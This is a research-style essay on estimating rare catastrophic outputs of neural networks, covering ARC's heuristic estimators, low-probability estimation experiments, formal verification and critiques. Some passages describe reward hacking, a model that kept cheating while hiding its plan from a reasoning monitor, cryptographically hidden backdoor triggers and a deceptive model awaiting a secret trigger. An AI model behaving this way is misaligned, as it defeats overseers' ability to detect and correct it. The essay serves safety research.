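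Size was the other obstacle. Nearly all earlier models that respect the symmetry had handled only networks with tens of thousands of parameters, according to *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026), because processing every weight takes more computation as the network grows. Their model processes individual neurons for a few steps and then merges each layer, attention head or block into a single node. This let them work with image networks of up to 86 million parameters, about 17,000 times as many as in the 2020 zoo. They report that the model matches or beats ordinary graph metanetworks with less computation, with the largest gains when training examples are scarce.

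Their tasks include detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network misbehave, and predicting an upper bound on how much a network's output can change when its input changes slightly. The labels for the second task come from a hand-designed estimator, so the learned estimator was trained to imitate it. The hand-designed estimator multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. If three layers can stretch it by at most 2, 3 and 1.5 times, the whole network can stretch it by at most 9 times.

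Estimators that work on larger networks still face the problem of extrapolating to networks larger than those they were trained on. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) studies this by training estimators on classifiers of one width and testing them on classifiers of other widths. Accuracy changes with width, so an estimator may rank the new networks well but predict values on the wrong scale, as in 2020. The paper therefore uses four measures of success, and on CIFAR-10 two of the designs did reasonably well on all four. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) extends the task to predicting a network's final accuracy while it is still in training.

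*Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (2026) still tests on part of the 2020 zoo, with 6,050 networks for training, and includes the weight statistics among its baselines. Good predictions of accuracy are also weak evidence of safety. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) cautions that they don't establish that the assessed networks are robust.

This history fits the bitter lesson less well than one might expect. Over six years, researchers have built more knowledge about networks into the learned estimators, such as how networks are wired, how they divide into layers and what symmetries they have. General-purpose models that read weights as a sequence scale to larger networks, but Kalogeropoulos and colleagues say these models typically need more training examples and tend to perform worse. Sutton would presumably expect them to outperform the specialized ones once they have enough examples, but examples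 of large trained networks are scarce.

### The presumption of independence

ARC's work started from mathematicians' habit of making estimates they can't prove. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of counting the primes among a trillion consecutive integers, starting at e to the power of one billion. About one in a billion integers of that size is prime, so a sensible guess is 1,000. One can be quite confident that the answer lies between 500 and 2,000, but proving it may require checking the numbers one by one, which is infeasible. The guess assumes that the primes in this range follow no undiscovered pattern.

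Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu's 2022 paper *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* turned this habit into the general rule that an estimator should treat two parts of a calculation as independent unless it is given an argument that they are related.

For example, let x and y be independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and let a = x + 2 and b = x + y + 3. What is the average of ab? The means of a and b are 2 and 3, so the first guess is 2 × 3 = 6. Then somebody points out that a and b both contain x. The exact rule is

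$$\mathbb{E}[ab] = \mathbb{E}[a]\,\mathbb{E}[b] + \mathrm{Cov}(a,b),$$

and the covariance is the variance of x, which is 1. The estimate rises to 7, which is correct.

A true argument can also make an estimate worse. Let c = y − x + 3, which has a covariance of −1 with a, and suppose we want to estimate the average of ab + ac. The first guess is 6 + 6 = 12, which is correct because the two covariances cancel. An estimator given only the argument about the link between a and b will move to 13. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can therefore push the estimate in the direction they want without saying anything false.

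"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" describes a hoped-for algorithm that could apply this kind of reasoning to any formal expression. Like a proof checker, which verifies a proof it is given but doesn't search for one, the estimator would be given its arguments. It would take an expression and a list of arguments and return a best guess that takes the arguments into account. The paper lists some properties the estimator should have. For example, its estimate of X + Y should be the sum of its estimates of X and Y, and if an argument proves that a quantity is at least zero, its estimate of that quantity should also be at least zero. The paper leaves open whether an efficient algorithm of this kind exists.

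The Alignment Research Center hoped to use such an estimator for more than rare outputs. One application is to find arguments that explain why a network performs well on its training data, then check whether the same arguments predict its good performance on a new input. If they don't, the network may be doing well there for a different reason, which could be a warning sign. Another application is to use the internal workings of a fast, untrusted network to predict what a slower, trusted one would answer.

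### The accuracy property that ARC gave up

Christiano and colleagues proposed a further requirement in 2024: an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If it knew that its guess was probably too low, it should already have raised the guess. In their notation, G(Y | Π) is the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π. One version of the requirement says that for any smaller set Π′ contained in Π,

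$$G\big(G(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\big) = G(Y \mid \Pi').$$

In words, the estimator's estimate of what its output would be after receiving more arguments should equal its current output. The law of iterated expectations has the same form. But an algorithm could satisfy this equation by treating questions about its own output as a special case, and its output may be hard to reason about anyway.

So they tried a version that one can check from outside, which they call accuracy. Take a distribution D over expressions Y, an estimator f, and some predictor X that is easy to compute. The estimator is accurate with respect to X if

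$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim D}\big[(Y - f(Y))\,X\big] = 0.$$

When X is the constant 1, this means that the average error is zero. For other predictors, it means that adding a multiple of X to the estimate would not improve it.

The first test problem was to estimate the average product of several normal random variables that depend on one another. When their means are zero, an exact formula splits the variables into pairs, multiplies the covariances of the pairs, and adds up the results for every possible pairing. The number of pairings grows from three for four variables to 654,729,075 for 20. Christiano and colleagues asked whether an efficient estimator could at least be accurate with respect to a few simple predictors. They proved that computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a difficult logical puzzle, and conjectured that other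 accurate estimators are intractable too. Approximate accuracy is feasible under some assumptions about the predictors.

The second problem was the permanent of a matrix, which resembles the determinant but has only plus signs. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc, and for an n × n matrix it has n! terms. Linear regression produced an estimator that was accurate with respect to three predictors, but it sometimes gave a negative permanent for a matrix with only positive entries, whose permanent must be positive. A more natural estimator built from the same predictors avoided this mistake but wasn't accurate.

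A smaller case shows how regression can go wrong in this way. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, the best straight-line fit to x² is x − 1/6. Its average error is zero, and its error is uncorrelated with x, so it is accurate with respect to both 1 and x. But at x = 0.1 it gives about −0.067, even though x² can't be negative.

These results led ARC to reject accuracy as the right way to express the requirement, but it didn't settle on a replacement. The second failure matters for learned estimators because least-squares regression automatically satisfies the accuracy property for every predictor it uses, over the distribution it was fitted to. ARC also wanted estimates to be reasonable for each individual expression, which zero average error doesn't guarantee, but it couldn't offer a general hand-designed estimator that did better. Its later matching sampling principle sets a goal that is easier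 to measure, since anyone can compare an estimator's error with that of sampling.

### Rare outputs of small transformers

While this theory was stuck, Wu and Hilton tested practical methods on three small language models, with one, two and four layers. Each model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), scores each of 48,262 possible next tokens, and outputs the one with the highest score. The task was to estimate how often a model outputs a particular token.

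The researchers used eight kinds of random input, such as English words, fragments of Python code and hexadecimal characters. For each kind and each model, they chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. A method could run the model roughly 65,536 times per target, which is usually too few for the target to appear even once under plain sampling.

Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling, which reweights its results to correct for drawing inputs from a different distribution. If some word normally appears once in a thousand inputs and the method includes it half of the time, each hit with that word counts for only 1/500. In general, if p(x) is the normal probability of an input and q(x) its new probability, then

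$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[\text{target}] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{target}]\right].$$

The simpler version uses gradients to find which tokens tend to raise the target's score, and makes those tokens more common in each position separately. The other version takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the target's score, so it can find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

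The other two methods, called activation extrapolation, work without finding an input that produces the target. The main version, quadratic logit decomposition, records the model's last internal activations on n random inputs. It splits each activation vector into a part along one important direction and a remainder, and treats the two as independent. Combining every first part with every remainder turns n real samples into n² artificial ones. With 65,536 samples, that gives about 4.3 billion combinations, and sorting lets the method count those that produce the target without trying them all.

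How much this helps depends on the split. For a target with a probability of 10⁻⁸, about 10,000 samples are enough to expect a positive estimate if both parts contribute equally. If one part contributes twice as much as the other, it takes about 28,000. If only one part matters, it takes 100 million, the same as plain sampling. If the two parts aren't independent, the estimate is biased regardless of the number of samples. The second extrapolation method, a simple baseline, fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

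Ordinary squared error would be useless as a score, since guessing zero for every target would look excellent. Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio between the true probability p and the estimate q:

$$D(p,q) = \frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1.$$

A perfect estimate has a loss of 0. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, while one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. The higher loss for underestimates suits safety applications, where underestimating a danger is usually worse than overestimating it. Before scoring, a three-parameter curve fitted to the right answers for other targets adjusted each method's raw estimates, so every method had a small learned part. The table shows the average loss over the eight kinds of input.

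| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Extrapolation, quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Extrapolation, normal curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Importance sampling was the most accurate method at every model size. The decomposition clearly beat the constant guess on the one-layer model, but its advantage was more than a third smaller on the deeper ones. None of the methods was very precise. Judging by the squared errors of the logarithms, which Wu and Hilton also report, the best method was typically off by a factor of about 5 on the four-layer model, the decomposition by about 9, and the constant guess by about 14.

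This was a setback for the hope that methods based on structure would perform best. It also fits Sutton's essay well, because importance sampling is a form of search. With many more samples, the decomposition improved for a while and then levelled off, still behind importance sampling. This suggests that the independence assumption, not a lack of computation, caused its weaker performance.

But the comparison was less even than it appears in the table. Importance sampling needed new runs for each target, while the decomposition used the same 65,536 runs for all of them, so for 256 targets importance sampling used over 200 times as many runs. The decomposition was also a weak representative of structural methods, since it used only the model's last activations and made one assumption about them. And Wu and Hilton didn't test a weight-reading network, so we can't tell from the experiment whether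 learned estimators would have beaten either approach.

Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because it doesn't require finding bad inputs, an advantage the scores don't measure. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, which developers already use. It involves finding bad inputs and training the model on them, so it helps only if someone can find those inputs.

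### Modelling the activations

The next step was to apply the same idea to every layer instead of only the last. An activation model describes how a network's internal activations are distributed over all inputs. The simplest analytic version models a layer's activations as jointly normal, calculates the means and covariances after the next layer, approximates that layer's activations by a normal distribution with those means and covariances, and repeats this until the output. This takes one calculation per layer and doesn't require running the network on any inputs.

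The weakness is that each step discards whatever the normal distribution can't express. Imagine a network whose first layers compute a scrambled bit h(x) from the input x and pass on both x and h(x). The later layers compute h(x) again and output 1 if the two bits match. They always match, so the right answer is 1. But an activation model that has lost the connection between x and h(x) will give the bits an even chance of matching and estimate 0.5.

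One alternative is to fit the distributions to activations recorded on sample inputs. This is easier and picks up dependencies that nobody derived. However, if one fits each layer separately, the earlier layers don't affect the estimate for the output, so the method only extrapolates from a sample of outputs. Another option is to learn only the coordinates, choosing combinations of neurons that are as close to independent as possible, and to use hand-designed formulas for the rest of the calculation.

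ARC thought that a full solution would need activation models rich enough to represent almost any structure in a network. Wu, the rare-output experiment's first author, went on to develop the analytic approach. His undergraduate thesis at Harvard (Wu, 2025) introduced "deduction-projection estimators", which track how activations change as they pass through a network instead of generalising from a finite sample of inputs. ARC's cumulant propagation (2026) has since taken this approach much further for networks with random weights.

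## The case for robustness and guarantees

Wu and Hilton ranked their methods by average loss, and the contests in Sutton's essay were also scored on averages. The four main arguments against judging a safety estimate by average accuracy concern labels for rare events, unfamiliar networks, training against the estimate, and structure deliberately hidden in the weights. People mostly make these arguments against learned estimators, but each also applies to some extent to hand-designed ones.

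### Labels for very rare events

Suppose that each of a million networks fails on a random input with probability 10⁻⁹, and that somebody wants to train an estimator on these networks, using their observed failure rates as labels. Running each network on a million random inputs takes 10¹² runs and produces about 1,000 failures in all. Roughly 999,000 of the networks never fail, so their label is 0, which is too low. Nearly all the others fail once and get a label of 10⁻⁶, which is a thousand times too high.

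Regression can cope with this better than one might expect. Let k be the number of failures in n runs of a network, and let q be the estimator's prediction for that network. A standard way to fit predictions to rare counts is to maximise the sum over all networks of

$$k\ln(nq) - nq.$$

If the true probability is p, then k is np on average, and the expected value of this expression is largest at q = p. So the correct probability scores best on average, even when nearly all the labels are zero. With 1,000 failures in total, a model that predicts the same probability for every network would be off by only about 3%, or 1/√1000.

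Precision falls quickly as the model becomes more detailed. If the model sorts the networks into ten equal groups, each group has about 100 failures and the error is 10%. With 1,000 groups, there is about one failure per group and the estimates are almost worthless. An estimator that takes thousands of weights as input has to learn how they matter from the same 1,000 failures.

Pooling also recovers what the networks have in common, so it can miss an exception. Suppose one of the million networks fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the usual rate. It has a 90% chance of never failing in its million runs. This network is probably the one that matters most for safety, but the estimator can flag it only if similar networks failed.

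A better reply to the shortage of labels is that an estimator could learn from failures with a probability of 10⁻³, for which labels are easy to get, and extrapolate to rarer ones. Whether this works depends on the tails. Suppose a model fails when some internal score exceeds a threshold, and the score exceeds half of that threshold once in 1,000 inputs. If the score is normal with mean 0, it exceeds the full threshold with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. If its upper tail falls off exponentially from 0, the probability is 10⁻⁶, which is about 3,000 times higher, even though the score is equally likely to exceed half the threshold in both cases.

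Hilton recalls that his team first tried to model a language model's output scores as normally distributed, but a normal curve fitted to the body of the distribution didn't capture the tails. They kept the idea of splitting the scores into two parts, which became quadratic logit decomposition.

Importance sampling could supply labels for rarer events, but only for failures that a search can find. Hand-designed estimators don't need labels for fitting, but they still need them for checking, and checking a probability of 10⁻⁹ by sampling already takes billions of runs. Anyone who used a formula for events with probability 10⁻¹⁵ would have to trust its derivation.

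### Networks unlike the training set

A learned estimator generalises from the networks it was fitted to. ARC's objection to this starts from its rule that a mechanistic estimator never assumes, "for any object", that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. If two neurons are correlated on 100 sample inputs, a mechanistic estimator may not assume that they are correlated in general, even if the samples came from a description of an earlier layer derived without any sampling.

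ARC illustrates the rule with prime factors. Give a whole number i the value λ(i) = +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Repeated factors count, so 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 gets −1. The task is to estimate the average value over the numbers up to 2³⁰, which is about a billion. Somebody factorises m of these numbers and adds up their values. There are then two natural estimates:

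$$\text{sampling: } \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{checked } i}\lambda(i), \qquad \text{mechanistic: } \frac{1}{2^{30}}\sum_{\text{checked } i}\lambda(i).$$

Sampling assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. The mechanistic estimate assumes that the values are +1 half the time and unrelated to one another, so the unchecked numbers contribute nothing.

If that presumption is right and m is 1,000, sampling typically misses by 1/√1000, or about 0.03, and the mechanistic estimate misses by about 1/√2³⁰, or 0.00003. But if every number had the value +1, the right answer would be 1. Sampling would get it exactly right, while the mechanistic estimate would be about 0.000001. ARC accepts that such an estimator could perform terribly. Mathematicians have proved that the values balance out on average but not that they are unrelated, although ARC notes that this would follow from the Riemann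 hypothesis.

The same values also show the risk of generalising from observed cases. In 1919, George Pólya conjectured that, for every n greater than 1, at most half of the numbers from 1 to n have an even number of prime factors. This holds for every such n up to 900 million, but first fails at n = 906,150,257.

A learned estimator breaks ARC's rule because its parameters are fitted to the labels of the training networks. Applying those parameters to a new network assumes that its weights and behaviour are related in the same way, and nobody has identified a reason why they should be. Even the straight line fitted to single neurons breaks the rule, although its slope agrees with the exact integral.

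However, an estimator can break the rule and still be accurate. Conformal prediction gives a statistical guarantee about any estimator's error, even if nobody understands why the estimator works. Suppose we measure the estimator's error on each of 999 networks that weren't used to fit it. If the next network comes from the same distribution, the chance that the estimator's error on it is larger than the tenth-largest of those 999 errors is at most 1%.

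It also has a limit, since the next network may be larger or trained differently, as happened when people applied the accuracy predictors of 2020 to a new dataset. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) rule has a drawback too. ARC describes a network with n input bits that outputs 1 on all hundred inputs somebody tries. A mechanistic estimator that starts from a guess of 0 and has no explanation for these outputs has to estimate the network's average output as 100/2ⁿ, which is practically 0 when n is large. Most people would guess 1, and if ordinary training produced the network, they would probably be right. ARC thinks that a short explanation exists whenever the average is 1, but the estimator can't use it until somebody finds it.

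### Training against the estimate

If developers train models to lower their estimated chance of a catastrophe, as ARC hopes they will, the training may favour networks for which the estimate is too low.

Choosing between finished models already has this effect. Suppose a developer has 1,000 models that each fail on one input in 10,000, and the estimator is typically off by a factor of ten in either direction (its errors in the base-10 logarithm are normal with a standard deviation of 1). The lowest of the 1,000 estimates will be around one in 17 million, so a developer who picks that model will think it about 1,700 times safer than it is, even though the errors in the logarithm average out to zero. Gradient descent effectively searches through far more than 1,000 candidates.

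Experiments with learned reward models show the same pattern. A reward model predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and developers train language models to raise its score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model so that they could measure the true score throughout. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate it and optimised language models against the imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. When they optimised by picking the best of many answers, the gold score followed

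$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where d measures how far the optimised model has moved from the original, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and by d = α/β all of the improvement has gone.

Detectors can fail in a similar way. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. A second language model, the detector, read the first model's written reasoning and penalised it for planning to cheat. Under strong training pressure, the first model often kept cheating but stopped writing down the plan, so the detector missed the cheating.

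Neither experiment used an estimator that reads weights, so it's unclear how large the effect would be for one that does. A defender of Sutton's argument could also point out that Gao and colleagues found larger reward models with more training data harder to exploit, and that a developer can retrain an estimator as the model changes. The attacks on KataGo suggest that retraining helps but doesn't remove the vulnerability, because new attackers beat the retrained programs too.

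Hand-designed formulas can be exploited in the same way. For example, a formula might estimate the probability of a catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of the three conditions it requires. At first each condition holds on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, so the estimate and the true probability are both 10⁻⁶. If training then halves each condition's probability but makes the three always occur together, the estimate falls to about 10⁻⁷ while the true probability rises to 5 × 10⁻³, 5,000 times its original value.

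With this danger in mind, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes the aim as breaking a large and frightening object into pieces that can't conspire. Examining neurons one at a time wouldn't achieve this, because deception would lie in how neurons interact and not in any single neuron. The pieces therefore have to be both simple and independent of one another. In the example above, the formula would need an explanation that changed as the conditions became linked. Even then, the estimate would be only as good as the program that decides what counts as a catastrophe, and ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than this program could learn to fool it.

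### Structure hidden in the weights

An estimator may need someone to point out a backdoor because, as Hilton notes, it isn't always possible to tell efficiently whether a network has one. Cryptography gives a reason to expect this difficulty.

Let G be a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches 128 random bits into 256 bits that no fast algorithm can distinguish from random ones. A program stores a 256-bit number t and misbehaves on an input x if G(x) = t. If somebody drew t at random, almost certainly no input triggers the misbehavior, because G reaches only a tiny fraction of all 256-bit numbers. But if somebody chose a random secret s and stored t = G(s), then s triggers it. Telling the two programs apart would require telling an output of G from random bits. So any fast estimator that reads only the finished program will give nearly the same answers in both cases, whether people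 designed the estimator by hand or trained it on data. A neural network can carry out the same calculation.

On random inputs, the program with the trigger misbehaves with probability about 2⁻¹²⁸, so no sampling test will find it, but someone who knows s can make it misbehave every time.

The general version of this idea is obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that nobody can work out how it operates. According to ARC, most cryptographers believe in a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation. ARC describes this as hiding everything about the original algorithm except its inputs and outputs from anyone who reads the finished code in a feasible amount of time. (The formal definition promises somewhat less. It requires only that the scrambled versions of two programs with identical behaviour can't be told apart.)

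Obfuscating a network's weights doesn't change its outputs, so sampling works as well as before. But it could prevent an estimator from doing better than sampling by reading the weights, which is the whole reason to use such an estimator for very rare failures. ARC concludes that if someone could obfuscate a model's weights in this way, standard mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case. The same would be true of a learned network that reads weights, however many examples it was trained on.

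One can reply that ordinary training may leave structure that is complicated but not deliberately scrambled. This is plausible, and it would help learned and hand-designed estimators alike. ARC doesn't want to rely on it, so it plans to watch the training process and record structure as it enters the weights. The limit therefore gives no reason to prefer formulas to fitted models, but it does favour methods that use a network's training history over those that use only the trained network.

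### What hand-designed estimators guarantee

Hand-designed estimators have weaker guarantees than one might assume from their mathematics. ARC's result for random MLPs concerns error averaged over random weights. If the average squared error is ε², then at most 1% of random networks can have a squared error above 100ε². This implies nothing about a trained network, because training selects unusual weights, which might be among that 1%.

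The Alignment Research Center has studied networks with one wide hidden layer and a trained second layer, and it doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work for them. The method keeps only the low-order cumulants, and for the worst choice of second-layer weights, the largest cumulants may be among those it drops.

The hand-designed estimator's guarantee has much the same form as the one conformal prediction gives a learned estimator, since both hold for typical draws from a stated distribution. But the hand-designed estimator has the advantage of a derivation that covers many widths and budgets at once and shows which assumptions it needs.

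The explanations that ARC wants to supply for trained networks wouldn't come with a guarantee either, because ARC doesn't require the estimator to check that they are true. Suppose that a training algorithm tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one whose average output happens to be unusually large. Someone who observed the training can report that the average is unusually large but can't give a short demonstration of it, so the estimator has to use the report without checking it. If explanations had to be verifiable, the estimator would need more time by a factor equal to the number of parameters, or a billion times more for a model with a billion parameters. ARC doesn't expect that to be practical.

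Further information can also overturn a heuristic argument. ARC says that some of its own examples are "extremely flawed" and could turn out to be wrong. It claims that whenever such an argument fails, a more sophisticated one explains the failure. That is a reasonable research hypothesis but hard to refute, since one can always suppose that the better argument exists and hasn't been found. It also gives little reassurance to a developer who has to decide today whether to deploy a model.

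### Formal verification

Formal verification offers a guarantee. A verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a required property, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set. If it can't find a proof, it looks for a counterexample.

The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest values that each neuron could take. For example, suppose that two hidden neurons both compute max(x, 0), and the output is the difference between them. The output is always 0. But if x lies between −1 and 1, each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so the method gives bounds of −1 and 1 on the output. These bounds are sound, meaning that the true output never falls outside them, but they are loose because the method ignores that both neurons depend on the same x. An independence assumption would make a similar mistake, but here the mistake can only widen the bounds.

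Better verifiers track formulas and split the problem into cases. Both neurons are 0 when x is negative and equal x when x is positive, so their difference is 0 in both cases, and one split gives the exact answer. But each neuron that might be on or off can require another split, so k such neurons can lead to 2ᵏ cases.

The annual competition VNN-COMP measures progress in these methods. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports eleven teams with 13 tools, and 24 regular benchmarks containing 3,373 problems. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for running out of time. Unlike average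 accuracy, the scoring deducted 150 points for a wrong answer, so a tool that guessed would need 15 correct answers for every mistake to break even.

| Tool | Approach | Problems solved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds with splitting | 3,164 (94%) | 1 |
| Vibecheck | several kinds of bounds, with splitting | 3,108 (92%) | none listed |
| PyRAT | bounds on sets of values, with splitting | 2,679 (79%) | none listed |
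| NeuralSAT | logical search with bounds | 2,637 (78%) | 94 |
| SuperSimple | attack search, then linear bounds without splitting | 1,551 (46%) | 14 |
| SobolBox | evenly spread samples, then optimisation | 559 (17%) | 2 |

SobolBox comes closest to a sampling method of the tools in the table, though it entered fewer than half of the benchmarks. Its developer describes its verdicts that a property holds as high-confidence but unsound, because untested inputs could still violate the property. Two people used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months.

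Solving 94% of the problems is limited evidence of success on a large scale, because the problems are narrow. The largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, accounts for only 18 of them, and some of those allow changes to just one pixel. The transformers have two or three layers, about 70,000 parameters, and around 60% accuracy on unaltered images. For these, the task is to show that changing each pixel by at most 1/255 can't change the answer.

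Verification establishes whether any input in a region causes a failure, whereas ARC wants to know how often failures occur. A large language model very likely gives a bad answer to some input, and finding one would show only that the probability of a bad answer isn't zero.

Sound bounds do have an advantage in training, though. A network trained to minimize an upper bound on its worst-case error can't score well by exploiting errors in the bound, because the bound is never too low. But accuracy can suffer, and many images can remain uncertified. Kaulen contributed a benchmark of image classifiers trained partly in this way. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255 allowed per pixel, one of these networks classified 83.5% of the images correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0% of all the images. When the allowed change rose to 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design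 were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 proof attempts were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

The guarantee also depends on the verifier being correct. One benchmark contains planted counterexamples that the usual gradient-based attacks have trouble finding, to catch verifiers that report a proof where none exists. Another turns logical puzzles with known answers into small networks. Rounding also causes problems, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic. The organisers would eventually like verifiers to output proofs that others can check.

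Learned estimators can benefit from all this. One of the benchmarks includes four neural networks that estimate how many rows a database query will return. The task is to prove that their errors stay within bounds and that their estimates move in the right direction when the query changes. A developer could in principle fit an estimator to data and then prove properties of it. But to verify an estimator of large networks, someone would first have to write down the correct answer in a form that a verifier can use, which is the original problem.

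### Objections from a former ARC researcher

David Matolcsi worked at ARC until January 2025 and left very sceptical of its agenda. He explains why in posts that ARC recommends, where he questions whether the group can build the estimators it wants and whether accurate estimates would be enough.

He thinks that estimating low probabilities may be too hard. His example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words that end in a threat to kill the user. The model could reach such an ending in countless ways, and he doesn't see how anyone could add up their probabilities. He also reads Wu and Hilton's experiment as evidence against the programme. In his answer to *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, he called it a negative result because the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline, though he allowed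 that first experiments aren't conclusive.

Another objection is that an accurate estimate can depend on how properties of the inputs are correlated. Suppose that a model behaves catastrophically only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and that each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. Treating the properties as independent gives a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, the probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times higher. The correlation is a fact about what people write, so analyzing the weights won't necessarily reveal it. ARC has answered that an estimate only needs to reflect the knowledge of such correlations that the model itself contains. Matolcsi says that after a year at ARC he still couldn't explain what that means.

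Matolcsi raises a related problem about explanations. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and ARC has to accept this as a brute fact about the data. But it can't also accept "the model behaves well whenever we test it" as a brute fact, because that would leave unexplained the behaviour it wants to investigate. Matolcsi couldn't see how to decide which facts ARC could accept without explanation. In 2026 an ARC researcher replied that the group had changed its approach and now wants to explain everything that is purely computation, using samples only to learn about the data and preferring simple facts. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact, whereas a claim that a given model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model. This change makes the goal clearer and more ambitious.

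The objection most relevant to guarantees comes from an old example of Christiano's. A deceptive model could behave well until somebody shows it the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. Developers don't know the factors, so they can't include them in a test. They could test the model on random numbers of the right length, but a random guess would have only about a 10⁻³⁰⁸ chance of being correct. Even with a perfect estimator, the risk estimate would be so small that training against it would have practically no effect. Matolcsi says that ARC recognises the problem and expects to need a more sophisticated version of the method, but that he knows of no proposed solution.

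He is more optimistic about a modest version, in which developers try to lower the estimate without relying on it as a true probability. That could improve adversarial training even with much simpler tools than ARC has in mind. ARC's ambitious version depends on pointing out structure in trained networks, and its researcher concedes that the group doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. He writes that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

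## Learned explanations inside a fixed estimator

ARC plans to learn the structure in a trained network through a search that runs alongside training. A fixed procedure designed by people then combines that structure with the weights to produce an estimate.

Learned explanations could be combined with a fixed estimator such as covariance propagation, which models each layer's activations as jointly normal. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs whose covariance the method might track. If the budget allows only 5,000 of them, the method needs a way to choose which. The Alignment Research Center suggests that extra information, which it calls advice, could list the covariances worth tracking, or a few important three-way correlations that the normal model ignores. The list would be learned, and the estimator would apply the same arithmetic to it for every network.

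### From a training run to an estimate

In one ARC researcher's version, a program monitors the training run and records structure as it enters the weights. A second step converts the record into advice. The estimator then uses the advice, the weights and a description of the inputs to estimate a quantity such as the probability of a catastrophe. Finally, developers train the model to lower that estimate.

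The program has to track training because it may not be able to extract enough information from the finished weights, as in the cryptographic trigger example. ARC's idea is that each fact the model learns, whether about chemistry or good moves in Go, also enters the advice. If the model's plan for causing harm relied on one of those facts, the estimate would take it into account.

Nobody has settled what form the advice should take. ARC's best guess is some kind of compression. Suppose a layer's 1,000 neurons are 100 copies each of ten different neurons. An estimator that treats all 1,000 as independent will underestimate the variance of their sum by a factor of 100. A short description that lists the ten neurons and the copying rule would show the estimator which neurons are copies. The estimator can check such advice by rebuilding the weights from the description and comparing them with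 the real ones. This would catch a false description, but not one that misses some of the structure.

The shortest description is sometimes too slow to use. A short program containing the rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed can produce AlphaZero's weights, but only by repeating the whole training. The ARC researcher therefore suggests that advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

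In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), another ARC researcher describes how much the advice should cover. A structured network with a trillion parameters would get a single explanation with roughly a trillion parameters, which would be enough for typical questions about the network. The explanation would leave out unstructured details, which the estimator would handle with more computation. A very specific question might need extra advice about as long as the question itself.

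ARC doesn't expect anyone to read such a document, because it thinks networks contain mathematical structures too complex for a person to understand fully. The explanation only has to be in a formal language that the estimator can process.

### Random, worst-case and trained networks

How much advice an estimator needs depends on where the network's weights came from. If they are random, ARC expects to need none. One problem it has solved is finding the probability that a random direction in space lies within 90 degrees of all k other directions, which were themselves drawn at random. This is equivalent to finding the probability that a one-layer ReLU network with random weights outputs only zeros. For 20 directions the probability averages 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, but it varies with the directions drawn. ARC's algorithm adds one direction at a time. After each step it replaces the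 result with the best-fitting polynomial of low degree, which keeps the number of terms within the budget. At the end it calculates the polynomial's average exactly.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reports that this approach competes with sampling in theory and in practice. But ARC has no solution for the case where a learning algorithm chose the directions, and it doesn't know whether a solution would need advice.

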